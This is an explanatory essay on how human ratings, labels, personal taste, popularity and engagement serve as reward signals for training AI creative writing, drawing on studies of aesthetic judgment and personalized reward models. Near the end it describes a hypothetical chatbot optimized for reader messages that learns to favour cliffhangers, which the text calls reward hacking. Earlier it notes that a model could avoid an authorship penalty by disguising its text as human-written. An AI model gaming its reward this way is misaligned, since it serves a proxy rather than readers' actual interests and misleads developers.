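An AI label may change what people say about a story more than what they do. Abel gave 654 participants a story with a human or an AI label and measured how much they would pay and how much work they would do to finish reading it. The AI label lowered their assessments of the story, but not their reading time or their willingness to pay or work. This held even for the 36% who said they valued human writing more.

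### Collecting ratings with and without labels

Blind ratings measure responses to the text, while labeled ratings also measure beliefs about who wrote it. Sears and Weisberg's figures imply that, if the effects of the text and the label simply add, AI stories rate about 6% higher on quality than human stories when both carry the same label, about 3% higher when every label is true, and about 9% higher when every label is false. A developer who used only true labels would see the 3% lead but could not separate the effect of the writing from the effect of the labels.

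Readers' tendency to rate writing lower when they know AI wrote it is less of a problem for much of preference optimization, because developers often ask readers to compare two outputs from the same model. If knowing that AI wrote both lowers each score equally, the penalty cancels out in the Bradley–Terry formula.

When readers compare a human work with an AI work and know which is which, the penalty for AI authorship lowers only the AI work's rating. A reward model trained on these ratings but given only the texts will tend to learn to score down whatever features distinguish the AI texts, such as rhymed four-line stanzas. It would then also give lower scores to human poems in the same form.

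Hiding the author does not remove readers' beliefs about who wrote a poem either, because they can still guess. Porter and Machery's participants tended to suspect AI when a poem puzzled them. If suspicion lowers ratings as an AI label does, a difficult human poem may receive lower ratings both for being hard and for seeming artificial. Researchers can check for this by asking readers to guess the author after rating the poem, then comparing the ratings of those who guessed AI with those who guessed human.

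### Whether authorship should count

Il Foglio concludes that the wish for a human author is an aesthetic prejudice. The argument is that changing a poem's author label doesn't change its words, so a reader who then rates it differently must be responding to something outside the poem. For example, the prize-winning stories did not become worse when Raj and colleagues attributed them to AI.

The opposing argument is that a poem is also something a person did. A poem about a parent's death may matter to readers partly as testimony from someone who has grieved, and a difficult form may impress them as an achievement. Some of the MFA-trained writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study similarly said that the value of writing lies in the process. On this view, researchers who used false labels misled participants about who wrote a poem, but the participants were not necessarily wrong to let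 authorship affect their ratings. Someone who admires a painting less after hearing that it is a forgery has not shown bad taste, even if the painting turns out to be genuine. The experiments show that beliefs about authorship affect ratings, but they cannot settle whether they should.

Some of the AI label's effect on ratings is bias. Who wrote a poem might reasonably affect how moving or meaningful it is, but not how it sounds. Porter and Machery's 14 qualities included both rhythm and sound, and the AI label lowered ratings for 13 of the 14, so it must have lowered them for at least one of those two. Raj and colleagues found no smaller penalty when they asked for objective quality and coherence, although a text is equally coherent whoever wrote it.

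Blind ratings are better for training, even if authorship is part of a work's value. Training can improve a model's poems, but it can't change the fact that a model wrote them. If the reward includes a penalty for AI authorship, the model can avoid it only by making its text look human-written.

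## Disagreement among readers and models of individual taste

Hiding who wrote a text removes one source of bias, but readers still disagree. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, agreement on the quality of prompted text, corrected for chance (kappa), was 0.41 among MFA-trained readers and 0.08 among general readers. Given each group's overall preferences, these figures imply that two MFA-trained readers chose the same excerpt about 77% of the time, and two general readers about 55% of the time.

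Readers disagree for at least three reasons. Some are careless and would answer differently if asked again. Some belong to groups with different standards, like the students and poets whose average ratings of the same poems barely correlated. Others have stable tastes of their own. A developer can reduce the effect of carelessness by checking readers' attention or collecting more choices. When groups differ, the developer has to decide whose standards to train on, and personal taste is a reason to train a model that adapts to each reader. A developer can't tell from the kappa for a single round of choices which of these reasons explains the disagreement.

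### What a low kappa can hide

General readers preferred the quality of the prompted AI excerpt in 50–62% of trials, depending on which model wrote it. If every reader independently picked the AI text 62% of the time, whatever the pair, two readers would both pick the AI text in 38.4% of cases (0.62²) and both pick the human text in 14.4% (0.38²), so they would agree about 53% of the time. That is the agreement expected by chance given their overall preference, so kappa would be zero. The preference would still be clear across 1,000 choices, because 62% is nearly eight standard errors from an even split.

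In this example, a kappa of zero means that readers do not agree about which pairs are the exceptions. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to favor whatever distinguishes AI prose from human prose, but it would learn nothing about which AI passages are better than others.

Readers who choose the AI text close to half the time can still agree on most individual pairs. After the model was fine-tuned, MFA-trained readers chose the AI text for quality 58% of the time, up from 27%, and their kappa rose to 0.67. They agreed on roughly 84% of pairs, so they largely shared a view of which imitations had succeeded. General readers favored the AI text more strongly (70%), but their kappa was only 0.12.

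Kappa also cannot distinguish firm preferences from wavering ones. If 62% of readers always chose the AI text and 38% always chose the human one, two randomly chosen readers would still agree 53% of the time and kappa would be zero. Researchers can tell the difference only by asking the same people again. Firm readers would repeat every choice, while wavering readers would repeat 53% of theirs.

Carelessness has a more limited effect than either kind of real disagreement. Readers who click at random pull every result toward 50%, but they cannot create a false preference if the order of the texts is also random. If 30% of readers clicked at random, an observed share of 62% would mean that the attentive readers chose the AI text 67% of the time. Its measured lead on the Bradley–Terry scale would be 0.49 points instead of 0.71. Random clicking shrinks the gaps between scores and weakens the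 training signal, whereas a difference in taste can change which story should score higher.

### Shared and private taste

Researchers separate error from taste by asking people to rate the same things twice. The psychologist Hönekopp introduced a way of doing this for faces in 2006. Leder, Goller and colleagues applied it to both faces and abstract art in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (2016). They had 95 women, mostly psychology students and none of them art experts, rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces on a seven-point scale, then rate them all again a week later.

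The method splits the variation in ratings according to where it comes from. If nearly everyone rates one painting above another, the difference reflects shared taste. If one person likes a painting much more than other people do, and still does a week later, that reflects private taste. If the person likes it only the first time, the method counts the change as error. Half of the women rated the images by their own taste, and their ratings divided up as follows:

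| Source of variation | Abstract art | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Shared taste (some images rate higher with everyone) | 16% | 45% |
| Private taste (a person's lasting likes and dislikes) | 47% | 26% |
| General generosity (some people give higher ratings throughout) | 13% | 10% |
| Error | 23% | 18% |

Small effects of the rating session make up the rest. Private taste accounted for 74% of private and shared taste combined for abstract art, and 36% for faces. Hönekopp had found an even split for faces. Counting raters' general generosity as part of private taste raises the shares to 79% and 44%.

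People's ratings of the artworks correlated at 0.71 with their own ratings a week later but at only about 0.2 with another person's, so carelessness explains little of the disagreement. The panel was large enough to make the average ratings very reliable (0.92), even though the raters' tastes were mostly individual.

The split between shared and private taste depends on which works people rate. Hönekopp warned that a set of very similar images could make private taste look more important than it is, so Leder and colleagues selected images that ranged from well liked to disliked. Preference pairs are often closer to Hönekopp's set of similar images, because two stories that one model writes for the same prompt may differ little in quality, and private taste may then decide more of the choices.

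Instructions also affect how much raters disagree, though less for art than for faces. Leder and colleagues asked the other half of the women to ignore their own taste and rate each image as people in general would. The private share fell from 36% to 27% for faces, but only from 74% to 68% for artworks. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.98 for faces and 0.64 for artworks. A developer who asks readers to judge what most people would like may get labels that depend less on personal taste, but the readers may guess wrong about what others like.

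Vessel and colleagues had people rate faces, landscapes, architecture and artworks, and also press keys rapidly to keep images they liked on the screen. According to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018), both tasks showed the most agreement about faces, then landscapes, and very little about architecture or art. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024) recalculated agreement from the original data by comparing each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. Their measure was 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, about 0.4 for architecture and 0.31 for artworks.

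Vessel suggested that people agree more about faces and landscapes because judgments of them affect everyday decisions. Bruder and colleagues tested a related idea with 62 listeners and 22 trained singers. They expected listeners to agree most about lullabies, the most universal kind of singing, and least about opera. But listeners agreed about opera as much as about lullabies, and more than about pop. The differences in agreement between kinds of images are therefore better established than the reason for them.

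Readers may share more of their taste in stories than viewers do in abstract paintings, because stories usually have recognizable people and events. *Taxonomy of Individual Variations in Aesthetic Responses to Fractal Patterns* describes an earlier experiment by Vessel and Rubin, in which people agreed more about real-world images than abstract ones. Vessel and Rubin suggested that people see similar meanings in pictures of real things.

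Readers can agree on what a text means but disagree about whether they like it. In *Individual Ratings of Vividness Predict Aesthetic Appeal in Poetry* (2017), Belfi, Vessel and Starr had people rate haiku and sonnets. Readers disagreed strongly about which poems were most appealing, but generally agreed about how positive or negative each poem's emotion was. Vivid imagery was the best predictor of a poem's appeal. Readers who all like vivid imagery can still have different favorites, because they may find different images vivid.

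### Two groups of readers

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for group differences by modeling what each reader valued. They combined five datasets totaling 1,471 stories and 101 readers. The readers included 68 business students who judged film synopses of about 80 words, ten online workers, and ten creative writing students who judged accounts of a fight between a pterodactyl and Ignatius J. Reilly, the hero of a comic novel. The other 13 were experts, including critics, editors and writers, from the *Art or Artifice?* and *Pron vs Prompt* studies.

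The researchers measured 17 features of each text. Some were simple, such as average sentence length, and others needed a language model, such as how predictable the words were or how much the mood varied. For each reader, they paired the rated texts and calculated how the two texts in each pair differed on every feature. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict from these differences which text the reader had rated higher. They then measured how much each feature contributed to the predictions, which gave every reader a profile of 17 numbers.

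An algorithm sorted the profiles into two clusters without any data on who the readers were. Most of the business students and online workers fell into one, where the important features included sentence complexity, readability and vocabulary variety. Most of the experts fell into the other, where theme, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and mood mattered more. The creative writing students split between the two.

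The profiles show that a feature mattered to a reader, but not whether the reader wanted more or less of it. Marco and colleagues inferred this from the texts each group tended to favor. On their measure of mood, where zero is neutral, Patricio Pron's synopses averaged 0.05 and GPT-4's 0.78. The critics greatly preferred Pron's, so the researchers concluded that experts like a less cheerful tone. But Pron's synopses differed from GPT-4's in many other ways, any of which could explain the critics' preference.

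Marco and colleagues use the two profiles to explain why studies of AI writing have conflicting results. Business students favored the AI text in 58% of comparisons, but experts favored it in only 13% and 2% in the two expert datasets. Taste may explain part of this gap, but the texts also differed. The business students compared AI synopses with ones by average writers, while the experts compared AI work with Pron's writing or stories from the *New Yorker*.

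The clusters have a similar weakness because each dataset had only one kind of reader, so apparent differences between experts and general readers could come from the datasets instead. Variety of theme, for example, has less chance to matter in an 80-word synopsis than in a full short story. There was also little data on each reader. Each creative writing student judged 13 stories, which make at most 78 overlapping pairs for estimating the importance of 17 features. Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of a gap between experts and general readers because both groups judged the same excerpts, but it provides less evidence about which features caused the gap.

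### What pooling does to a minority

When readers differ in taste, a single reward model has to combine their preferences. Suppose 70% of readers prefer style A, 30% prefer style B, and both groups are firm. A Bradley–Terry model trained on all their choices gives A a lead of

ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85

If the reference model writes in each style equally often, the optimal policy's odds of writing in A are exp(0.85/β) to 1. With β at 1, it writes in A 70% of the time, which matches the share of readers who prefer A. With β at 0.1, the odds are about 4,800 to 1, so it writes in A more than 99.9% of the time and almost never in the style that the other 30% of readers prefer.

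If every reader instead wavered, choosing A 70% of the time, the policy would be the same. With β at 0.1, these readers would almost always get the style they usually prefer, whereas 30% of the readers with firm preferences would almost never get theirs.

Writing in both styles in proportion to their popularity still often gives readers the style they don't prefer. With firm readers and β at 1, a reader chosen at random gets their preferred style 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). With β at 0.1, the policy almost always writes in the majority style, which raises the figure to 70% but means the minority rarely gets the style it prefers. A policy could do better than 70% only if it had information about which reader it was writing for.

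### How models of individual taste work

A personalized reward model gives a work a separate score for each reader. In the Bradley–Terry formula, r_A becomes r(A, u), the score of work A for reader u.

Learning r(A, u) is difficult because any one person will make only a small number of choices. The simplest approach is to train a separate model for every reader, but this makes no use of other readers' choices. Most methods therefore train one model on many readers and add a compact description of each reader.

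A reader embedding represents a person's taste as a list of numbers, which a model learns along with its other parameters. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) uses these embeddings in PAMELA, a model that predicts how much a particular person will like an image. For a new user, PAMELA makes an embedding from the person's ratings of about 15 images. It averages numerical descriptions of those images, giving more weight to the ones the person rated highly, then finds the five known users with the most similar averages and blends their embeddings.

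Other models represent each reader as a mixture of a few types. Suppose one type scores the shampoo story 1 point above the asylum story and another scores it 1 point below. A reader who is 80% the first type and 20% the second would give the shampoo story a lead of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points, and so a 65% chance of being preferred. These models need little data per person because they estimate only the proportions, but their predictions are poor for someone who resembles none of the types.

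A third method treats a reader's taste as a latent variable, which a model can't observe directly but can infer from the reader's choices. After a few comparisons, the model has a range of plausible tastes for the reader instead of a single guess. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) notes that comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so the model may learn scores on very different scales for different readers, which makes it hard to train one policy for all of them. The paper therefore converts the scores to a bounded scale, based on how likely each output is to win a comparison.

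The remaining approach puts the reader's history into a language model's prompt. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) has a language model guess which of two responses a user preferred and explain why. It discards the explanations that led to a wrong guess, and the model writes a short description of the user from the rest. The final prompt combines this description with the user's most informative past choices. For images, *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) similarly infers a user's criteria from a few pairs, then applies them to new images without further training for that user.

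Ryan and colleagues compared several of these methods on real chatbot users, most of whom had made few choices. With the same medium-sized language model, their method predicted 62% of choices by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots. The reader-types method predicted 57% and the latent-variable method 55%, with margins of error of 4 to 6 points. On a second dataset, which focused on values and controversial topics, the latent-variable method scored highest at 58%, compared with 55% for Ryan and colleagues' method. Low scores were to be expected because the researchers had kept only pairs on which several language models disagreed. Neither dataset was about fiction, and no method was clearly best on both.

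### Predicting one reader's taste in writing

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test for creative writing. The researchers hired 60 people through the freelance site Upwork, without requiring literary training. Each person chose one passage from each of 100 pairs. The passages were about 150 words long and came from old and modern novels, Reddit stories, poems, workshop fiction and AI writing. The researchers dropped two early participants who had spent under ten seconds on each pair, then added attention checks, which one later participant failed.

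Three people judged each set of pairs, and their average kappa was 0.14. Yet 54 of the 60 readers chose the AI-written text over the human-written one more than half the time. As in the example with a kappa of zero, most readers shared a general preference but agreed little about particular pairs.

Chung and colleagues trained a separate model for each person on 90 of their choices, tested it on the other ten, and repeated this until every choice had been used for testing. The best models predicted 75.8% of choices correctly, and about 70% when trained on only 15 choices. They concluded that a small sample is enough to model personal taste.

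These two figures are too high, because the researchers tested each model after each of ten rounds of training and kept the best result. With only ten test questions, luck alone can produce a good score. If every answer were a coin flip, the best of ten independent rounds would average 74%. A model changes only gradually between rounds, so the real inflation is smaller, but neither figure is reliable evidence of how well the method works.

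The paper's simpler models give a better estimate. Logistic regression, which gives each measured feature of a text a fixed weight, was right about 62% of the time using 90 of the reader's choices, and this result did not depend on picking the best round. A language model that wrote a profile of the reader from 90 choices was right 61% of the time. Language models that saw five of the reader's choices were right only 55–56% of the time.

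A model of one reader also learns what most readers like, so even the 62% partly reflects shared taste. Chung and colleagues trained another model on many readers at once. It started from weights common to everyone and adjusted them slightly using each person's answers to a survey about reading habits. It predicted 63% of the choices of people who were not in its training data, about the same as a logistic regression trained on each person's own choices. Ninety choices were too few for the personal model to do better, but the shared model had far more data, so the comparison does not show that private taste is unimportant.

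The paper also found that majority preferences were harder to predict than personal ones, with best results of 67.7% and 75.8% respectively. The comparison is unfair because picking the best round of training could raise scores much more on the personal tests, which had ten pairs each, than on the majority tests, which had about 200 each.

The researchers had a language model rate the passages on 13 qualities, such as suspense and vivid imagery, then grouped readers by the qualities that predicted their choices. The largest group, with 21 people, had only mild preferences. One reader was grouped alone because of an exceptionally strong liking for dialogue. On average, readers favored suspense, vivid images and themes of identity, and disliked repetition and fragmented sentences. A single reward model could learn these common preferences, but it could not match the taste of the reader who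 wants dialogue above all.

### Predicting one person's taste in images

The evidence for images is stronger because there is more of it per person. Maerten and colleagues collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 AI-generated images. Around 15 people rated each image, and each person rated 365 on average. For new users who had rated 15 images, their model, PAMELA, predicted which of two images the user preferred 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, a widely used reward model that gives every user the same prediction. This small advantage may not all come from personalization, since PAMELA was trained on ratings from the same project and HPSv3 was not.

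A stricter test uses only pairs of images on which two people disagreed. A model that gives each image one score for everyone will be right about one person and wrong about the other, so it scores exactly 50%. PAMELA scored 55.2% for new users, with fifteen ratings from each, and 61.4% for people whose earlier ratings, a few hundred each, it had trained on. The small set of ratings therefore reveals a little about a person's taste and the larger set considerably more, though even with the larger set the model gets almost four in ten of these pairs wrong.

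Some of these errors are unavoidable, because people often like two images almost equally. When the researchers left out pairs with close ratings, PAMELA's accuracy on all kinds of pairs rose to nearly 80%. HPSv3 also improved, and the gap between them widened only slightly.

Maerten and colleagues also tested whether people preferred images made for them. A language model repeatedly rewrote a prompt, an image generator drew the results, and PAMELA chose the version it predicted a given user would like best. Six users then compared images made for them, images made for the other five, and images from the original prompt, without knowing which was which. Images made for the viewer had an Elo score of 1065, compared with 1038 for those made for other users and 1016 for the originals.

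On that scale, a viewer would choose an image made for them over the original about 57% of the time, and over one made for someone else about 54% of the time. Tailoring images to the individual helped, but images made for other people also beat the originals, so some of the improvement came from tastes the users shared. All six users had supplied ratings for PAMELA's training, so a new user with 15 ratings would probably benefit less.

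### Whether personal models trap readers in their present taste

A model that learns from a reader's past choices may keep supplying similar work. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, notes that recommendations that follow a user's preferences too closely can create a filter bubble, where the person rarely meets anything new. The concern is greater for a model that writes the stories itself, because it won't run out of similar ones as a library recommender can.

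The arithmetic of pooling supports this objection because it applies to one person's choices as well as to a population's. Suppose a reader chooses a comedy over a tragedy 70% of the time. A perfectly accurate personal reward model scores comedy 0.85 higher than tragedy, and with β at 0.1 the optimal policy writes this reader about one tragedy for every 4,800 comedies. The policy therefore almost never satisfies the reader's occasional wish for a tragedy, just as pooling across readers suppressed the minority's taste.

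A pooled model does not avoid the problem, however. Dhingra also observes that averaging different people's preferences produces models that fail to distinguish between users. A reader in the minority may then be confined to the majority's taste instead of their own. Narrowing depends mainly on how strongly a developer optimizes the reward, so a higher β would restore some variety with either kind of model.

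A stronger version of the objection is that taste can develop. A reader may find a difficult poet dull at 20 and love the same poet at 40, but a model trained on their choices at 20 would have stopped offering that kind of poem. A twin study, *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, offers some evidence that experience shapes taste in human-made images. How closely people's taste in abstract images matched the average seemed to depend only on their environment, not their genes. The study suggests that the same might hold for visual art and music, but this has not been established. If it does hold, a model that supplies much of what someone reads could also change what they like, for better or worse.

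None of the experiments with personal models followed people long enough to see whether their tastes narrowed. A developer could guard against narrowing by reserving some outputs for unfamiliar kinds of work. Latent-variable models are well suited to this because they estimate the uncertainty about a reader's taste, which the developer could use to pick stories whose appeal to that reader is hard to predict. The reader's response would also improve the model.

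Developers could also consider what readers say they want. In the survey that Chung and colleagues gave before the comparisons, 37 of the 43 people in four of the taste groups said they read to expand their view of the world. Asking readers which of two short passages is more appealing reveals little about whether a story has done that. To train for it, a developer would need to ask a different question, such as whether readers are still glad weeks later that they read the story.

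## Popularity, sales and engagement as measures of quality

Asking readers to judge stories is slow and expensive, whereas sales figures, ratings and reading times already exist in huge numbers and come from people who chose a book for themselves. *Measuring Literary Quality* (Feldkamp, Bizzoni and colleagues, 2024) reports that *The Da Vinci Code* alone had about 2.26 million ratings on Goodreads, a website where readers rate and review books, compared with 10,920 choices in Chakrabarty and colleagues' whole experiment.

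Sales and other counts are imperfect measures of quality because they depend on how many people came across a work as well as how many of them liked it. Suppose a million people see an advertisement for one novel and 1% buy it, while 20,000 people hear of another and 10% buy it. The first sells 10,000 copies and the second 2,000, although people who heard of the second were ten times as likely to buy it. A famous author, a large publisher or a well-timed release can raise sales without any change to the text. Feldkamp and colleagues cite research by Wang and colleagues, who found that marketing, the publishing house and the author's visibility play a central role in book sales. Marketing can also affect ratings, and the librarian Price (2025) describes a study of the rise of sponsored content on Goodreads.

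Readers also bring expectations about genres and authors. *Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test* (2020) compared ratings of short, anonymous fragments of novels with ratings of the same novels in a large Dutch survey that named them. Without the names, readers rated two thrillers as more literary than survey respondents had, and two literary novels as much less literary. The ratings also no longer differed between female and male authors. Part of the change may come from the use of fragments, since a page or two may not show the suspenseful plot that marks a book as a thriller.

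### The same songs in parallel markets

Each song or book is released only once, so nobody can normally tell how a hit would have done with a different start. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) solved this by running several copies of one market at the same time. They built a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, could play and rate 48 songs by unknown bands and download them for free.

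The researchers randomly put a fifth of the visitors in an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others each entered one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Download counts started at zero in every world, and each world had about 700 visitors. In the first of two experiments, the songs appeared in random order. In the second, the songs in each world appeared in order from most to least downloaded there.

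Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song has the same share of downloads and approaches 1 when one song has them all. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and inequality was greater when the page ranked the songs.

Salganik and colleagues measured unpredictability as the difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds, averaged over all pairs of worlds and all songs. A song with 6% of the downloads in one world and 2% in another differs by 4 percentage points. Some of this difference is chance, because each world in the first experiment had only about 830 downloads, or 17 per song. To account for chance, they randomly split the independent group in half 1,000 times and compared the halves in the same way (described in their supplement). Shares differed more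 between worlds than between halves (p < 0.01 in the first experiment and p < 0.001 in the second), so visitors' influence on one another added unpredictability beyond chance.

Quality, measured by popularity among visitors who could not see one another's choices, still mattered. Songs that did very well in this independent group seldom did badly in the other worlds, and songs that did very badly seldom became hits. Songs between these extremes could end up almost anywhere. But the independent visitors picked what to play from names alone, so this measure of quality partly reflects which names were most inviting.

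The two experiments also differed in ways other than the strength of social influence. Ranking put popular songs at the top of the page, and people may click whatever is there. Participants were 36% female in the first experiment and 74% female in the second.

Visitors played fewer than four songs each on average, so the download counts could have a large effect just by influencing which songs they played. In the first experiment, visitors downloaded about 30% of the songs they played, whether or not they saw the counts. This fits the idea that the counts mainly changed which songs people played, although the rates for individual songs could have changed without affecting the overall rate.

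*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, inverted the true counts so that unpopular songs looked like hits. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, but not for the market as a whole.

When a story gets an early lead in votes by luck, a reward model can't predict the lead from the text, so the luck adds noise to the training data, as careless clicking does. Influences that correlate with features of the text do more damage because the model can learn them. If a site promotes romance heavily, a reward model trained on its votes will tend to score romance higher, even if readers who saw every genre equally often would not prefer it.

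### How a prize changes a book's ratings

A literary prize can change a novel's audience without changing its text. In *The Paradox of Publicity* (2014), Kovács and Sharkey compared thousands of Goodreads reviews of 64 books, half of which had won awards such as the Booker Prize and half of which had been finalists but lost. After the announcement, the winners gained more readers than the other finalists, but their ratings fell more sharply. Dawn reported that the winners' ratings fell by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale over two years, while the runners-up kept their high ratings.

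The researchers also predicted what ratings a book's readers would give it. Before the announcement, the predictions were the same for future winners and losers, but afterward they were lower for winners, according to Science 2.0. The prize had drawn in people who wouldn't normally read or like that type of book. Sharkey told Chicago Booth that the negative effect disappeared once their model accounted for these changes in taste and for the rise in popularity.

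An average can fall this way without any reader changing their mind. If 1,000 early readers give a novel 4.0 on average and 1,000 later readers give it 3.5, its overall rating drops from 4.0 to 3.75. The finalists provide a good comparison, although 64 books from prestigious literary prizes may not be typical of other fiction.

After the prize, the same text had more readers but a lower average rating. A developer who used readership to measure quality would conclude that the prize had improved the book, while one who used ratings would conclude the opposite.

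### Familiar paintings and bad paintings

People can also come to prefer things because they have seen them before, often without remembering them. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. Cutting (2003) investigated whether this effect helps famous paintings stay famous. He paired 66 Impressionist works with similar ones by the same artists, then counted how often each appeared in Cornell University's library books, finding 4,232 appearances in 980 books. Adults preferred the more widely reproduced painting in a pair about 57% of the time, although those in the first study recognized fewer than 3% of the images. Children's preferences did not follow the counts.

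Publishers may reproduce better paintings more often. To separate exposure from quality, Cutting showed a psychology class the rarer painting of each pair four times during the course and the common one once, for about two seconds each time. When 116 students chose between them, they picked the more widely reproduced painting only 48% of the time. Its lead on the Bradley–Terry scale fell from 0.28 to −0.08, a large change for a few brief viewings. However, Cutting compared these students with a group from two years earlier rather than assigning people randomly, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

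Repeated exposure may not make people like every painting more. *How do you know if ‘bad’ art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with works by John Everett Millais, a respected English painter, and Thomas Kinkade, an American painter whom one critic accused of "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". People liked Kinkade's paintings less after repeated exposure, but their liking for Millais's didn't fall. In the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it*, one of the researchers reports that people liked Millais's paintings more. The team concluded that the effect of exposure depends on artistic value.

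In *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*, a reply to a philosopher who had cited this result, Cutting objected that one bad artist cannot represent all bad art. A proper test would need at least two good and two bad artists from the same period, with similar results within each pair. Overexposure could also explain the result. Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect* describes a 2017 meta-analysis in which liking rose with exposure and then fell. People may have tired of Kinkade's paintings sooner because they were simpler, not because they were bad.

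The choice of bad art can also bias the results. While planning follow-up experiments, Meskin and colleagues considered using paintings by Armen Eloyan, whose work one critic had linked with deliberate badness. They dropped him because they liked the paintings more over time. If researchers exclude supposedly bad paintings for this reason, they are more likely to find that exposure doesn't make people like bad paintings more.

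Cutting left quality out of his account of how paintings stay famous because he had no way to measure it, and he never claimed it was irrelevant. The two results are compatible if exposure helps good work more than bad. A developer could test this for fiction by having people reread stories several times and recording how their opinions change.

### Bestsellers, ratings and the canon

Researchers who study literature with computers have used sales, prizes, Goodreads ratings and lists of classics as measures of quality. Feldkamp and colleagues compared 14 such measures on more than 9,000 novels published in the US between 1880 and 2000. The table shows averages for some of the groups, and the award groups include finalists.

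| Novels | Goodreads rating | Number of ratings | US libraries holding the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 3.75 | 14,246 | 536 |
| By authors in the Norton anthologies | 3.74 | 74,425 | 688 |
| By authors often assigned in English courses | 3.78 | 109,832 | 738 |
| Pulitzer Prize | 3.91 | 135,290 | 1,499 |
| *Publishers Weekly* bestsellers | 3.94 | 120,454 | 1,291 |
| Romance awards | 4.09 | 31,595 | 1,078 |

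Novels by canonical authors have far more ratings than the average novel but are not rated higher. Romance award novels are rated the highest in the table but have relatively few ratings. Bestsellers are both widely and highly rated. The bestseller list also overlapped more with the authors assigned in English courses than with any other group, so some authors are both commercially successful and canonical.

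The figures for canonical authors include all their novels in the collection, even minor ones, but the minor works don't explain why the canon's ratings are ordinary. For the Penguin Classics series, the researchers also counted only the novels in the series. These had an average of 194,615 ratings each, compared with 57,105 for all novels by the same authors, but their average rating was hardly higher (3.76 against 3.72).

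Goodreads users nevertheless recognize the canon. When they vote for lists of classics and of the best books of the 20th century, their choices overlap with the works in anthologies and university courses. Feldkamp and colleagues suggest that a single reader may recognize two kinds of quality, one closer to literary standing and the other to enjoyment. They cite a survey by Koolen and colleagues in which Dutch readers agreed more about how literary a novel was than about how enjoyable it was. A developer who asks readers "Which story did you enjoy more?" may therefore get different labels than one who asks the same readers "Which is the better work of literature?"

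*Good Books are Complex Matters* (Bizzoni, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2024) found that each category of perceived quality has its own linguistic profile, so training on these labels could also push prose in different directions.

Whether widely read books are also highly rated depends on the sample. *Effects of Complexity and Publicity in Reader Polarization* (Bizzoni, Nielbo and Feldkamp, 2025) found no correlation between the number of ratings and the average rating across 809,297 titles, but a correlation of 0.37 among 7,939 novels chosen partly because many libraries held them. Readers also disagreed more about canonical novels and novels with demanding prose. Average ratings don't show this disagreement, because a novel with equal numbers of five-star and two-star ratings averages 3.5, the same as one with equal numbers of fours and threes.

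*Are some books better than others?* (Rosenbusch and Korthals, 2025) argues that readers should ignore strangers' ratings. In 566,121 Goodreads ratings, differences between books accounted for only 3.5% of the variation and differences between readers for 30%. But that 30% reflects how generously each reader rates in general, which cancels out when one person compares two books. The remaining 66% combines readers' tastes for particular books with error. Readers also choose books they expect to like, which can hide differences between books.

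A small share for books does not make a large average meaningless. If the ratings come from different readers, the reliability of an average of n ratings is

3.53 / (3.53 + 96.47/n)

The reliability of the average rating reaches 0.70, the threshold used in the consensual assessment technique, at 64 ratings, and 0.97 at 1,000. An average of 1,000 ratings is therefore a stable measure of how a book's readers respond to it, but a poor guide to whether a particular person will enjoy it.

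### Predicting bestsellers from their text

Archer and Jockers, whom Feldkamp and colleagues cite, looked for signals that predict whether a book will become a bestseller. Such predictions have to be judged against how rare bestsellers are. Feldkamp and colleagues' collection includes 139 bestsellers, about 1.5% of the total.

Suppose a program correctly classifies 80% of bestsellers and 80% of other novels. If it is tested on equal numbers of each, 80% of the novels it picks will be bestsellers. But in a collection of 9,000 novels with 139 bestsellers, it would pick about 111 bestsellers and 1,772 other novels, so only 6% of its picks would be bestsellers. A program that rejected every novel in the collection would be 98.5% accurate but useless. Among all published novels, the share of correct picks would probably be even lower, because this collection favors books that many libraries hold.

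Predictions can also depend on information outside the text. *Understanding Book Popularity on Goodreads*, a conference paper that Price (2018) summarizes, predicted popularity with a correlation of about 0.61, or 37% of the variation. User engagement and the author's prestige were crucial to the result, so it is not evidence that a novel's words predict its success. Music Lab suggests a further limit on prediction, since the same songs differed in popularity across worlds that began identically.

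### Engagement as a reward

Engagement measures, such as time spent or chapters finished, depend less on covers and advertisements than sales do, because people usually buy a book before reading it. Behavior also matched opinion in the first Music Lab experiment, where songs with higher star ratings were more likely to be downloaded by people who played them (correlation 0.87). But the bands hadn't written their songs to maximize downloads in that experiment, whereas training a model on engagement rewards anything that raises it, including features unrelated to quality.

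Suppose a chatbot writes serial stories, and its reward is the number of messages the reader sends afterward. An ending that resolves the plot brings one more message on average, and a cliffhanger brings four. A reader who leaves satisfied produces the same low reward as one who leaves bored. With β at 1, optimal training multiplies the odds of a cliffhanger by about 20 (e³). If the developer wanted good stories, this shift toward cliffhangers is reward hacking, even though the extra messages are real.

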